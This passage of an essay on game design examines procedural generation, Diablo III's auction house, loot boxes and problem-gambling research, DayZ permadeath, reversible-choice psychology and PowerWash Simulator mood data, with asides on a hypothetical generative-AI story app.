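Karth's account is broader and allows generated things to carry meaning in three ways. An individual object can reward close attention. A mass of objects can create an overall impression, as a forest does even if nobody cares about any one tree. Repetition can also be meaningful, as in an orchard, where the straight rows imply that somebody planted them. A generator fails when it puts variety where players won't notice it. The space game Elite: Dangerous could generate many different space stations, but pilots usually approached them end-on, watching the docking port, so they mostly missed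 the differences.

In Minecraft and Dwarf Fortress, the variety affects play. MIT Technology Review describes how Minecraft generates a new world of rocks and lakes for each player from a limited set of blocks. Diamonds occur only at certain depths, as Karth notes, so a player who learns the rules knows where to dig. Villages are rare enough that players examine them individually. Players can also dig up almost any block and build with it.

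In Dwarf Fortress, the player runs a colony of dwarves in a world with a generated history. Skilled dwarves carve engravings that refer to that history and to events in the player's own fortress. These engravings are a partial answer to Felix Nolan's earlier complaint about a generated world. In the same video, which Willison quotes, Nolan describes opening a contraband chest full of harvested organs. Nolan thought it would have been interesting storytelling if someone had put it there on purpose, but nobody had. Nobody designs a particular engraving in Dwarf Fortress either, but it still has a reason to be there, because a dwarf was recording something that happened in that world.

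No Man's Sky recovered. By July 2018, three updates had added more story, vehicles, large player-built bases, and planets with more character. A fourth, NEXT, added full multiplayer. The A.V. Club still found the universe "alien, sure, but bland", but reported that the players who had stayed had formed a galactic federation with its own police force and calendar, and that one had built an enormous working pachinko machine. By late 2024, 81% of the game's Steam reviews were positive, according to TechPowerUp.

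That rating includes the angry reviews from 2016, so later ones must have been considerably more positive. The recovery is consistent with Short's view but doesn't prove it, because later reviewers often knew what the game was when they bought it, and the updates changed many things at once.

### What failed

The number of planets also did some harm. Hello Games had promised that the first player to reach a planet could name it and be recorded as its discoverer. But if the launch-day players on Steam had shared the planets equally, each would have had about 87 trillion. Anyone could be first somewhere just by landing, and almost nobody else would ever see the name. Cook suggests generating places for a community instead, on the principle that "There are many like it, but this one is ours". The federation's members did something similar by settling a tiny corner of the universe, where they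 could meet and hold one another to rules.

Compton also believes that quantity can spoil good work. *Conceptual Art Made Real* (Karth and Compton, 2023) describes a "Bach faucet", a system that produces endless material at least as good as a treasured original and so makes the original less valuable. The name comes from a program by the composer David Cope that wrote music in the style of Bach. Because the supply of music was endless, listeners had no reason to play one sonata instead of another, and Cope eventually destroyed the program's database.

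No Man's Sky can't test that idea, since few people thought its planets were as good as the best handmade ones. Minecraft gives a reason to doubt that the idea holds everywhere. A player can generate a new Minecraft world at any time, but it won't contain the house she spent a month building in the old one. Lasting changes like this can make a world irreplaceable to her, even if new ones are easy to generate.

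The best explanation for the failure of the original No Man's Sky is that the differences between planets changed too little of what the player did, so mining a red planet was much like mining a blue one. Sameness explains more of the failure than quantity does, but Minecraft has plenty of sameness too. Motherboard's reviewer had learned from Minecraft that infinite space doesn't mean infinite possibilities, yet Minecraft is one of the most popular games ever made.

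The game also had scarcity. Jumps between star systems needed fuel, and the rarest resources occurred only in certain systems. But this scarcity mostly made players repeat the same tasks on planet after planet, which The Ringer described as drudgery. This evidence suggests that lasting results do more for meaning than scarcity does, though the games compared also differ in many other ways.

### Generative AI

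Today's generative models can vary far more than the color of a planet. In Rabii and Cook's terms, their |*G*| is enormous because training encodes patterns from a vast amount of human work. A reader would need much longer to learn the range of such a model than a player needed to learn the range of No Man's Sky.

Kreminski (2025) argues in *Endless Forms Most Similar* that the oatmeal problem comes back when people use short prompts. A trained model normally stays fixed, so only the prompt and a random seed can vary its output. When Kreminski asked an image model for a "cat pirate", the pictures conveyed little more than a typical cat as a typical pirate. More detailed prompts gave pictures that suggested particular places and stories. Kreminski also cites several studies in which people's work became more alike when they used AI tools. Those studies date from 2020 to 2023, so newer models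 may do better. In the essay *Beyond Slop*, Simon, an artist who builds AI tools, offers the opposite opinion, that each generation of models gets worse at anything outside its training data.

The story app could avoid the problem of short prompts by using months of reading history as a very long prompt. It could change the setting and style in each chapter so that the reader doesn't notice any pattern in the prose. But that variety wouldn't make a choice in one chapter matter in the next, so Short's question would remain. If dead characters keep coming back, the reader will learn to expect it.

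## Diablo III's auction house and the sale of artificial scarcity

Players of No Man's Sky found it tedious to gather scarce resources. In Diablo III, which the American company Blizzard released in 2012, hunting for scarce equipment was the main attraction. Blizzard later said that it had damaged the game by making that equipment easy to buy.

The player fights through dungeons, and the monsters she kills drop random items such as swords, helmets and rings. Better equipment lets her kill stronger monsters, which drop better equipment. Most drops are useless to her because they are weak or suit another class of character. A barbarian's axe, for example, does little for a wizard. The monsters never run out, so a good item is scarce only because it takes a long time to find.

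### The auction houses

From 2012, players could sell items they found to one another in two auction houses, one using the game's gold and the other using real money. The real-money auction house existed only in the PC version, according to Digital Trends' *Blizzard announces the end of the ‘Diablo III’ auction house*. Players of Diablo II had done much of their trading on outside websites. Blizzard's production director, John Hight, explains in *Diablo III Auction House Update* that the company wanted to offer a convenient and secure alternative.

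The auction houses made the best equipment easier to buy than to find, because players could buy what others had found. Suppose a sword drops once in every 1,000 hours of play, on average. A player who hunts for two hours a day can expect to wait well over a year for it. But if 500,000 people each play for two hours a day, they find 1,000 of these swords daily. Many of the finders already own a better sword or play a class that can't use it, so they sell it, and the price falls until a player can buy one with the gold from a few evenings of play.

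Cheap swords also made the player's own finds less exciting. Full Cleared's *Diablo III Patch 2.0 Review* describes players hunting endlessly for upgrades while the auction house was "a few clicks away". A find that would have thrilled her in a game without a market now had to be better than what she could have bought that evening.

In February 2013, Blizzard's developers said they were trying to move players from "farming the auction house" back to farming monsters, according to PC Gamer's *Diablo 3 auction house closing in March 2014*. A month later Jay Wilson, who had led the game's design, said the marketplace had "really hurt the game". In September Blizzard announced that it would close both auction houses on March 18, 2014. Hight wrote that the auction houses undermined the core of Diablo, which he summed up as "kill monsters to get cool loot". Josh Mosqueira, the game's director,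 said they had made getting items "way too convenient".

Hight also acknowledged that many players used the auction houses. This supports the third step of the critics' case, that users do not restore limits on their own. A player who preferred to find her own sword could have ignored the market, but she would have progressed more slowly than her friends and known that every hour of hunting was optional. In Suits's terms, the rules no longer excluded the more efficient means of getting the sword. However, Hight's notice gives no figures on how players felt, and some who bought their equipment may have been happy.

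The case gives less support to the second step, that optimizing for engagement removes limits. Blizzard presumably wanted people to keep playing, yet it restored a limit that many players had been avoiding, because its designers thought about why the game had become less rewarding. A system trained only to increase the next day's playing time might not have arrived at the same solution.

### Loot 2.0

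Three weeks before the closure, Blizzard released a redesign of the game's item drops called Loot 2.0. According to Engadget's *Loot 2.0 comes to Diablo 3 in massive new patch* (2014), items became more likely to suit the class of the character who found them. Barbarians mostly found items with strength, and wizards mostly found items with intelligence. Blizzard also strengthened Legendary items, which were supposed to be the best in the game but could be weaker than ordinary ones. It restricted trading by binding most crafted items and the best finds to their owners, according to Shacknews' *Diablo 3 patch 2.0.1 out now with Loot 2.0*.

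According to Diablo Wiki's *Loot 2.0*, players saw far fewer items overall, but better ones. The changes also included an improved drop rate for Legendary items (htxt.co.za, 2014). Mosqueira had said at a 2013 panel, reported by The Escapist, that the aim was to make playing the game the most rewarding way to get items.

Blizzard bet that good items would matter more in a more generous game, which is puzzling if rarity is what gives an item its value. Players who had always hunted for their equipment now found good items more often, and those who had always bought it no longer could, so both groups now had to get a new sword by fighting. That fits Nozick's view that people want to do things, not just have the results, and the common tendency to value what one has worked for.

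Earning still needs some scarcity. If every monster dropped a perfect sword, a player would have nothing left to earn after the first one. Scarcity seems to have mattered in Diablo III because it gave players a reason to fight, and the auction houses removed that reason even though the drops stayed rare.

The case can't prove this, because the same patch replaced the difficulty levels, removed the cap on one kind of character progress and added clans, and a paid expansion followed soon after. The auction houses might also have done less harm if the original drops had been better.

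### When rewards weaken interest

Real-money sales may also have weakened players' interest in playing for fun. Someone who fights monsters for fun and then starts selling the items the monsters drop may come to see the game as a source of income, and lose interest when the income stops. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect: after getting an outside reward for something they already enjoyed, people are less inclined to do it for its own sake.

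To test for the effect, researchers choose an activity that people already like and reward one group for doing it but not another. Then they stop the rewards and see how much each group continues in its own time. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes two early studies of this kind. One used puzzles and headlines for a student newspaper, and the other used drawing with the nursery-school children who had shown the most interest in it. In both, the rewarded group later did less of the activity than the unrewarded group.

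According to self-determination theory, a reward can feel like pressure, which reduces a person's sense of autonomy, or like a sign that she is doing well, which supports her sense of competence. Its effect should therefore depend on what she has to do to get it.

Deci, Ryan and the psychologist Richard Koestner tested this by combining 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) did the same with 142 experiments. Both report effects as *d*, the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people continue longer than the average rewarded person. The table shows how rewards affected what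 people chose to do after the rewards had stopped.

| What the reward depends on | Example from a game | *d*, 1999 | *d*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Coins for every ten minutes of play | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Finishing | Coins for clearing a dungeon | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Doing well | Coins for clearing it quickly | −0.28 | −0.24 |

Praise had the opposite effect (*d* = 0.33 in Lehtivuori's analysis). Unexpected rewards had no significant effect, presumably because nobody could have been working for them.

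The effects were much weaker when researchers asked people how interesting they found the activity. In Lehtivuori's analysis, rewards for taking part reduced reported interest slightly (−0.16), and rewards for doing well increased it slightly (0.11). Reported interest is the more relevant measure here because meaning is closer to what people report than to how long they keep doing a puzzle.

Other psychologists think the danger is exaggerated. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in a 1994 meta-analysis that the harm was small and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that this analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. Cameron's group then did a new analysis and found that rewards increased people's later interest in dull tasks. For interesting tasks, they found harm only from tangible rewards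 that people expected and that depended little on how well they performed.

The two sides therefore agree about promised prizes for taking part in something enjoyable, the kind of reward most like a daily login bonus. They disagree mainly about rewards for doing well. Lehtivuori's results suggest that one reason is that the answer depends partly on what is measured. People given such rewards went on to do less but reported slightly more interest.

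Overjustification probably explains only a little of what went wrong in Diablo III, and the convenience of buying items is a simpler explanation. Most overjustification experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with young children, and measured interest after the rewards had ended, whereas players could keep selling. Blizzard also closed the gold auction house, where sellers did not earn dollars. And Loot 2.0 gave players better rewards for killing monsters, which should have made things worse if rewards in general were the problem.

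The effect is more relevant to apps that reward people for using them. If the story app gave its reader a coin for every chapter, she would probably read more while the coins lasted, and an operator watching daily use would count that as a success. Any loss of interest would show up only when the coins stopped, which gives the operator a reason never to stop them.

### Scarcity as a sales technique

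Diablo III suggests that designers should protect some limits. But "preserve scarcity" would be a poor general rule, because many games already use scarcity to increase spending and playing time. A company can copy a virtual sword at almost no cost, so the sword is exactly as rare as the company wants it to be. Common techniques include:

- **Loot boxes**, which are virtual packages with random contents. Players can earn some of them, but the controversy is mostly about those that cost real money.
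- **Energy timers**, which give a player five attempts, for example, and then make her wait half an hour or pay for another.
- **Streaks**, which count consecutive days of use and return to zero if she misses one.
- **Limited-time offers**, such as an outfit that is on sale only this weekend.

A streak relies on lasting consequences as well as scarcity, since the player can't undo a missed day. So the objection also applies to a rule that designers should preserve lasting consequences.

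Sellers often combine these techniques. GambleAware's *Lifting the Lid on Loot Boxes* describes companies giving players free boxes and then charging to open them, or hiding the cost behind an in-game currency. *Better than industry self-regulation* cites an academic estimate that loot boxes appear in 36% of the most-played PC games on Steam, although figures from Europe's age-rating body suggest they appear in only 2–3% of console and PC games overall. In a survey of nearly 2,500 children for the British government, 45% had spent money on them, according to DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026).

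Loot boxes use what psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule, in which a reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts. A café that gives away every tenth coffee uses a fixed ratio, so a customer with nine stamps knows that the next cup is free. A loot box buyer never knows whether the next box will hold a reward, because each has the same chance as the one before. She always has some reason to try again and never reaches an obvious place to stop.

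The cost is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a box costs $3 and has a 1% chance of containing the sword she wants. Let *E* be the number of boxes she should expect to buy. She has to buy one, and 99% of the time she is then back where she started, so:

*E* = 1 + 0.99*E*, which gives *E* = 100

The expected cost is therefore $300, but luck makes a large difference. The chance of still having no sword after *n* boxes is 0.99ⁿ.

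| Boxes opened | Money spent | Chance of still having no sword |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | $207 | 50% |
| 100 | $300 | 37% |
| 229 | $687 | 10% |
| 300 | $900 | 5% |

Someone who has spent $900 without success should still expect to spend another $300, because the boxes she has already opened don't improve her chances. A notice of a "1% chance" is accurate, but few buyers will work out that one in ten will spend $687 without getting the item they want.

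Like loot boxes, Diablo's monsters give random rewards after an unpredictable number of attempts, but a loot box charges for each attempt and takes away the fight.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Researchers have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes report more gambling problems. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) reports that the correlation in one meta-analysis was 0.26, which is small to moderate.

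*Gaming and gambling behaviours among Italian adolescents* (Mosconi, Bertuccio and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest recent surveys, covered 11,965 Italian students aged 15 to 19. Those who spent more than €5 a month on loot boxes had 4.76 times the odds of problem gambling (plausible range 2.55 to 8.88), after adjusting for age, sex, region and family finances. Spending more than €50 a month on in-game purchases of any kind was associated with only 1.64 times the odds, which suggests that randomness matters more than spending in general. Only about 4% of the students met the criteria for problem gambling, so most of those who bought loot boxes probably did not.

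The pattern also appears among adults who already gamble. *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study of 3,709 Canadians who gambled at least monthly and played video games. More than half of those who bought loot boxes were at moderate risk or had a gambling problem, compared with about a fifth of those who didn't. The link remained after the researchers accounted for other forms of gambling, and only gambling machines were more strongly linked to problem gambling.

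Both surveys questioned people once, so they can't show whether loot boxes lead to gambling or appeal to people who already like it. Studies that follow people over time help a little. Palmer and colleagues recruited young adults in British Columbia and contacted them again six months later. Of the 54 non-gamblers who returned, seven had started gambling, too few for a standard analysis to show reliably whether loot box spending predicted it. When the researchers added information from their earlier, larger study, each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 27% higher odds of starting to gamble. Spending on items bought directly did not predict it. The 27% estimate relies on the earlier data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

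A Belgian team questioned more than 2,000 young players twice, a year apart. Those who played games with gambling-like elements were more likely to gamble with real money later, according to Science Media Centre's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025). This supports the idea that such games lead some people to gamble, but an appetite for risk could still explain both the gaming and the gambling.

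Companies should have to justify selling loot boxes even if the boxes don't cause gambling problems, because they still seem to take more money from people with such problems. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* makes a similar point, that causation in either direction could be a problem. The European Commission proposed in November 2026 to stop games selling loot boxes to under-18s, according to Petrov (2026) in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*.

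None of these studies measured whether players found the games meaningful. They still give reason to worry about generative AI, because an app could tune scarcity to each user. The story app might estimate how many dull chapters a reader will tolerate before she quits, and give her a brilliant one just before that point.

### A test for limits

A useful test has to distinguish a sword that drops in Diablo III from the same sword in a $3 box, since both are random and both are rare because a company decided they should be. Two questions help:

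1. Would a user who understood the limit choose to have it, if she could get the same product without it at the same price?
2. Does the provider gain more when the limit frustrates her more?

A limit probably serves the user if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. If the answers are reversed, it probably exploits her. The answers below are judgments, not survey results.

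| Limit | Would an informed user choose it? | Does the provider gain from frustration? |
|---|---|---|
| Good items come only from play | Often, because the hunt is the point of the game | Not directly, if nobody can pay to skip the hunt |
| Energy timer with a paid refill | Rarely | Yes, because frustration sells refills |
| The same timer with no refill | Sometimes, as a reason to stop for the evening | No |
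| Loot box with a 1% chance | Sometimes for the thrill, rarely for the item | Yes, because each failure can lead to another sale |
| Streak | Sometimes, to build a habit | Yes, if fear of losing it brings her back or sells repairs |

Many players would probably have welcomed an auction house in 2012, because the drawbacks of convenience were hard to imagine in advance. Providers should therefore ask the first question again after people have lived with and without a limit. They should also look beyond enjoyment in the moment. In a survey of 506 young people aged 10 to 14, reported by the University of Plymouth, excitement and enjoyment were the strongest motives for buying loot boxes, but fear of missing out and compulsion were also strongly related to potentially problematic gaming.

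The second question can also miss things. The search for fuel in No Man's Sky was tedious even though nobody profited directly from it. A provider can also benefit from players' time as well as their money. A player who stays up until three in the morning hoping for one more drop may spend nothing but still raise the company's engagement figures.

The same limit can pass or fail depending on whether the app also sells a way around it. If the story app releases one chapter a week to everyone, its reader may enjoy the wait and guess what happens next. If it also sells the next chapter early for a dollar, it earns more by making the wait harder to bear.

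## Games with permanent loss and games with none

A player who dies in DayZ, a game about surviving a zombie apocalypse, loses her character and everything it was carrying, whereas breaking a streak only resets a number. In PowerWash Simulator, the player cleans dirty objects with a pressure washer and can hardly lose anything. Both games have devoted players, so comparing them helps show what permanent loss adds to an experience and whether an experience needs it.

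### Death in DayZ

In most video games, a player loses little when her character dies, because the character reappears at a nearby checkpoint. Under a rule called permadeath, a dead character is lost for good. The rule goes back at least to the dungeon game Rogue, and later games modeled on it, known as roguelikes, usually keep it. When a character dies in a roguelike, the player starts again in a newly generated dungeon and usually keeps only what she has learned.

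In DayZ, characters die permanently in a world full of strangers. Carter and Allison's *Guilt in DayZ* describes a map of 225 square kilometers shared by up to 64 people. A new character arrives on the coast with almost nothing and has to scavenge for food, water, medicine and weapons. Zombies, hunger, illness and other players can all kill the character. Anyone nearby can then take the dead character's belongings, while the player starts again on the coast with a new character, perhaps hours away from friends.

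The game has no official teams or goals. A stranger may trade with the player, join her or shoot her. The built-in voice chat works only within 50 meters, so she has to get close to find out which.

### What players say about loss

The best evidence on how permanent loss feels comes from an online survey of 1,704 DayZ players in January 2014, when the game was still an unfinished early release. Allison, Carter and Gibbs report in *Good Frustrations* that 51% of respondents rated their enjoyment of "the consequential nature of death" at 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and another 26% rated it at 4. Only 9% chose 1 or 2, and most of those who chose 1 still described permadeath as an essential and positive part of the game. Some named it as their favorite feature.

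Nobody seems to have enjoyed dying. Players described intense frustration at losing equipment and having to find another canteen, backpack and can opener. A few were sad about the character, but most minded the lost work more. But they valued knowing, while their characters were alive, that they could lose everything. One player became very careful and rather paranoid whenever he was carrying good equipment. Many described a rush of adrenaline on meeting another player, before either had fired a shot.

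An earlier study by Carter, Gibbs and Greg Wadley (2013) used interviews and discussions in online communities. As Allison and colleagues summarize it, permadeath made players feel more invested in their characters, gave them moral dilemmas and made their encounters with others more intense. The game critic Brendan Keogh reached a similar conclusion after playing Minecraft under a permadeath rule. The rule changed the whole experience even though Keogh retired the character before it died.

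These players may have been describing a thrill rather than meaning. Allison and colleagues suggest that one process at work is excitation transfer, in which arousal from one event carries over to the next. Someone watching a horror film is frightened when the killer appears, and her heart is still racing when the heroine escapes, so the relief feels stronger. A DayZ player who survives an ambush might enjoy it for the same reason. But few people would call a roller coaster ride meaningful, though it also produces relief.

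The players' complaints are better evidence for meaning. They accepted most deaths but objected strongly to dying from a software bug, and many also objected to being shot from a distance by someone they never saw. The penalty was the same in every case, so its size can't explain the difference. Respondents called the bad deaths "random" or said they had "no reason". Players learned nothing from such a death that they could use next time, and they had no story to tell their friends. *Fear, loss and meaningful play* makes the same distinction between good and bad permadeath, and argues that permadeath has to be meaningful to be a good experience.

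"Unfair" would describe the bad deaths almost as well as "meaningless", but either way, permanence alone was not enough to make a death meaningful. A death is a consequence, in the sense used so far, when it results from the player's choice, such as crossing an open field at noon. A death from a bug is just as permanent, but it doesn't result from anything she chose.

West (2020), in *It’s All Fun and Games until Somebody Dies*, proposes that people play such games because permanent death leads them to appreciate the experience, which is different from enjoying it. This would explain why some respondents gave permadeath the lowest score for enjoyment but still wanted to keep it.

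### Guilt and distrust

Permanent loss also changes what players do to one another, because killing someone in DayZ can destroy days of that person's work. Carter and Allison report that more than 90% of the survey's respondents had at least once felt bad about killing another player, and 17% said they always did.

This is unusual for a shooting game. In 2006, Christoph Klimmt and colleagues interviewed ten German players of violent games and concluded that when teams fought each other, players cared only about winning and didn't engage in moral reasoning at all. DayZ players have no assigned enemy, so they are free to let a stranger go.

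That freedom may matter as much as the loss. Carter and Allison analyzed 250 of the written answers, and relatively few mentioned what the victim had lost. Most were about whether the killing was justified, and guilt was strongest when the victim had been friendly or innocent. Nobody expressed sympathy for the virtual character. The survey has no comparison group playing DayZ without permadeath, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the freedom.

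One respondent had accidentally killed a teammate in crossfire and slept badly for several nights. More than a year later, the teammate was still using the incident to make him act as bait. This is a clear case of accountability. The teammate had lost something, objected, and kept asking for amends, which he could do because he was a real person who remembered what had happened.

High stakes can also make people treat each other worse. A player with a week's work in her backpack has a good reason to shoot first, and so does the stranger walking towards her. *Pelaaja on pelaajalle susi* (2015), a Finnish analysis whose title means roughly "player is a wolf to player", argues that pre-emptive violence became the prevailing way to play. Carter and Allison emphasize that many players also traded, formed camps and treated the sick. Both can be true of the same game, since the risk of losing everything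 also makes a kind act more impressive. But a designer who adds permanent loss to make strangers matter to each other can't assume they will become friends.

### The players who leave

The survey can't show how many people permadeath drove away. Its organizers advertised it on DayZ forums, Reddit and Twitter, and most of the responses came after the game's lead developer promoted it. Someone who quit after losing a few characters would probably never have seen it. The respondents were also 98.4% male, with an average age of 23. One said he stopped playing for a couple of weeks after each death and then came back, but other players presumably quit for good.

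The games researcher Lisbeth Klastrup has warned designers against making death so harsh that it discourages players, and many studios have responded by making permadeath optional. Diablo III lets players create "hardcore" characters who die for good, Minecraft has a similar mode, and No Man's Sky added one in 2017. The strategy series Fire Emblem instead started with permanent death, and its newer games offer a casual mode in which fallen soldiers return after the battle.

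Letting players choose whether loss is permanent assumes that they can predict which version they will prefer after living with it. If they can, the choice seems ideal, since people who want permanent loss can have it and nobody else has to.

### Choices people can take back

In *Decisions and Revisions*, the psychologists Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested the related assumption that people know how they will feel about a choice they can't undo. They ran a short photography course for 64 Harvard students. Each student took 12 photographs of things at the university that mattered to them, learned to develop prints in a darkroom, and made large prints of their two favorites. The instructor then explained that the project needed to keep one of them.

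Some students had to make a final choice because their print would go to England right away. The others had several days to change their minds, and the instructor promised to phone before sending anything. Within each group, some students predicted how they would feel about their prints in a few days, while the rest later reported how they felt.

The students who made predictions expected the chance to swap to make no difference. But students who went home with a print they couldn't swap grew fonder of it, relative to the one they had given up, than students who could swap. The pattern was much the same about a week later, after the chance to swap had expired. Only one student asked to exchange her print, and Gilbert and Ebert left her out of the analysis.

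Gilbert and Ebert explain this with what they call the psychological immune system. People try to change what they dislike, and when they can't, they look for reasons to like it. A student who has given up the other print for good starts to notice how well the light falls in the one she kept, while a student who can still swap keeps noticing the faults in hers.

The main result comes from 25 students, 13 who couldn't swap and 12 who could. If the chance to swap made no difference, a result this strong would occur about 3% of the time. Students also knew before they chose whether the decision was final, so those who couldn't swap may have chosen more carefully.

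A second experiment removed that problem. Students ranked nine art posters, then chose either their third or fourth favorite to take home. They learned whether they could exchange it during the following month only after they had chosen. Fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, while those who could did not. This result came from 29 people and was right on the usual threshold for statistical significance.

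Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About two-thirds (66.3%) chose the version that allowed exchanges, in which people had ended up less satisfied.

### Later studies of reversible choices

*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility: An Empirical Overview* (2016) states that research has "unequivocally" linked reversible decisions to lower satisfaction and more regret. Several studies support this. *Keeping one's options open* found that a decision stays on people's minds while they can still change it, and that this takes up some of their working memory. According to a later summary, *Reversible decisions* (2013) found that people who had made a final choice thought more about the good points of what they chose and the bad points of what they rejected.

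Li, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, had 130 graduate students in Shanghai hire a manager for an imaginary company from three similar résumés. Students who could revise their decision became less satisfied with it, although only three of them changed it. The effect was very large, much larger than Gilbert and Ebert's, and the procedure may have inflated it. Before giving their final ratings, the students answered questions about whether they would regret their choice and how much better things might have been with another candidate. Those questions would probably trouble students more if they could still change their choice.

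Other results are less favorable. In *Virtual Choice Architecture and Online Dating* (D'Angelo, 2017), online daters chose a potential partner from either 6 or 24 profiles. Being able to reverse the choice had no effect on satisfaction by itself. A week later, however, the least satisfied were the people who had chosen from 24 profiles and could still change their minds. If that result holds up, reversibility does the most harm when there are many alternatives, which is worrying in any system that can always generate another option.

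*Reversibility* (Ang, Liu and Davvetas, 2020) reports that reversible decisions lowered satisfaction when people were judging quality, but that the effect was weaker when they were choosing by taste. This fits poorly with the original experiments, since favorite photographs and art posters seem to be largely matters of taste. The effect is probably real in some settings, but "unequivocally" is too strong.

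The effect also doesn't explain the appeal of DayZ. A photography student who made a final choice still had a good print, but a DayZ player who dies has nothing left, and the survey's respondents described frustration rather than a growing fondness for the outcome. Permadeath seems to help players by making them pay attention before they act, whereas finality helped the students after they had chosen.

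The experiments do give designers a reason not to rely entirely on a settings menu, since many people who choose the reversible option may be avoiding something they would have liked. The strategy game XCOM 2 offers a useful compromise in its optional Ironman mode, which keeps a single save and overwrites it as the game goes on, so the player can't simply reload an earlier save after a bad decision. This partly answers the earlier worry about limits that a person can lift whenever she is tired, because she chooses the mode once, at the start, before anything has gone wrong.

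### A game with almost nothing to lose

PowerWash Simulator is strong evidence that a game can be good without the threat of permanent loss. The player runs a small cleaning business and washes dirt off things such as skateparks and Ferris wheels. She earns credits for each job and can spend them on a better washer. The main career mode has no time limit, and nothing attacks her.

Matti Vuorre, Nick Ballou and other researchers worked with the game's developer, FuturLab, on a special edition that asked players about their mood. At most six times an hour, a character called "The Researchers" asked, "How are you feeling right now?", and players answered by moving a slider between "Very bad" and "Very good". The question also had a 10% chance of appearing at the start of each session, before play began. *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play* (Vuorre, Ballou et al., 2024) analyzed 162,325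 answers from 8,695 players over 67,328 sessions.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average player's mood rose from 0.749 at the start of a session to 0.783 during play. Most of the rise came in the first 15 minutes.

The average hides a good deal of variation. Vuorre and colleagues estimate that individual players' typical changes have a standard deviation of 0.058. If those changes follow a bell curve, the share of players whose mood rises is:

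P(change > 0) = Φ(0.034 / 0.058) ≈ Φ(0.59) ≈ 72%

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above the mean. So nearly three-quarters of similar players should see a lift, and the rest should see no change or a drop.

The study had no control group, so it can't show that playing the game caused the change. Someone who comes home after a stressful day might feel better within 15 minutes whatever she does. The rise was also larger for players who started in a worse mood, as one would expect if unusually bad moods tend to pass. Players who aren't enjoying themselves may quit before the next question appears, leaving happier players to answer it. The University of Oxford's *New study reveals positive mood changes during video game play* (2024) calls for randomized trials that compare the game with other leisure activities, and cautions that one rather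 unusual game may not represent the rest.

The PowerWash study also measured mood rather than meaning. It had no questions in common with the DayZ survey, so the two games cannot be compared on the same scale.

Unlike in the story app, the player's work in PowerWash Simulator stays done. A Ferris wheel she has cleaned doesn't get dirty again while she works on the next part, and she keeps the washer she earned. The game has lasting results without any threat of loss. An app could likewise keep everything its reader had done without ever punishing her, though critics of engagement optimization often treat lasting results and the threat of loss as the same thing.

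### Why both games can work

Self-determination theory may explain how such different games can both succeed. Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski applied it to games in *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006). In three of their four studies, people played games such as Super Mario 64 in a laboratory and then answered questions about the experience. Players who felt more autonomy and competence tended to enjoy a game more and to want to play it again. In the fourth study, a survey of people who played large multiplayer online games, relatedness also mattered.

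On this account, loss is valuable only if it helps meet one of these needs. The table shows how each game might do so. The table is an interpretation, since neither the DayZ survey nor the mood analysis measured the three needs.

| Need | DayZ | PowerWash Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No set goals, and a free choice between helping, robbing and avoiding strangers | Cleaning in any order, at the player's own pace |
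| Competence | Survival takes skill, and most deaths teach the player something | Dirt visibly disappears, and the equipment improves |
| Relatedness | Real people can rescue or betray her | Very little, since the research edition had no multiplayer mode |

The theory also helps explain why DayZ players hated certain deaths. space4games' *Why Good Games Sometimes Feel Bad* describes research in which players' sense of competence suffered when they faced unfair obstacles or when their choices seemed meaningless. It also distinguishes having a need frustrated from simply not having it met. A death caused by a bug would frustrate the need for competence, while an evening of cleaning alone would leave the need for relatedness unmet without frustrating it.

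One weakness of this explanation is that the three needs are easy to find in a game after it has succeeded, because almost any popular game lets players choose something and get better at something. A stronger test would measure the needs in two versions of the same game, one with permadeath and one without, and predict which players would prefer each. FuturLab's special edition included questions about autonomy and competence, but Vuorre and colleagues set those answers aside to study mood.

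### Hours played and well-being

If games are good for people when they meet these needs, hours played should be a weak predictor, on their own, of whether someone benefits. For years, researchers testing this had to rely on players' own estimates of their playtime, which are often wrong. Some game companies have since shared their playtime records.

Niklas Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski matched such records with surveys of 3,274 people in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021). They played either Animal Crossing: New Horizons, a gentle game about living on an island, or Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville, a cartoonish shooter. People who played more reported slightly higher well-being. The study couldn't show whether playing made people happier or happier people played more.

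*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games over six weeks. Changes in playing time had little or no effect on later well-being. The researchers estimated that a typical person would have to play about ten hours a day more than usual to notice a difference. Players' reasons for playing mattered more. Those who played because they wanted to tended to report higher well-being, and those who felt they had to play tended to report lower.

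Heavy play could still harm some people and help others, which these averages would hide. Only a small share of the players the companies invited took part, and those whose gaming was out of control may have been less likely to reply. The results don't support the common belief that more hours of play are generally bad for people, but they do suggest that playing time is close to useless as a measure of how much good a product does.

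Both games show how the measure can mislead. The median PowerWash session lasted about 39 minutes, but most of the improvement in mood came in the first 15. The remaining time may have kept the player in a good mood, which is worth something, but a system that rewards the developer for every extra minute would reward those later minutes as much as the early ones.

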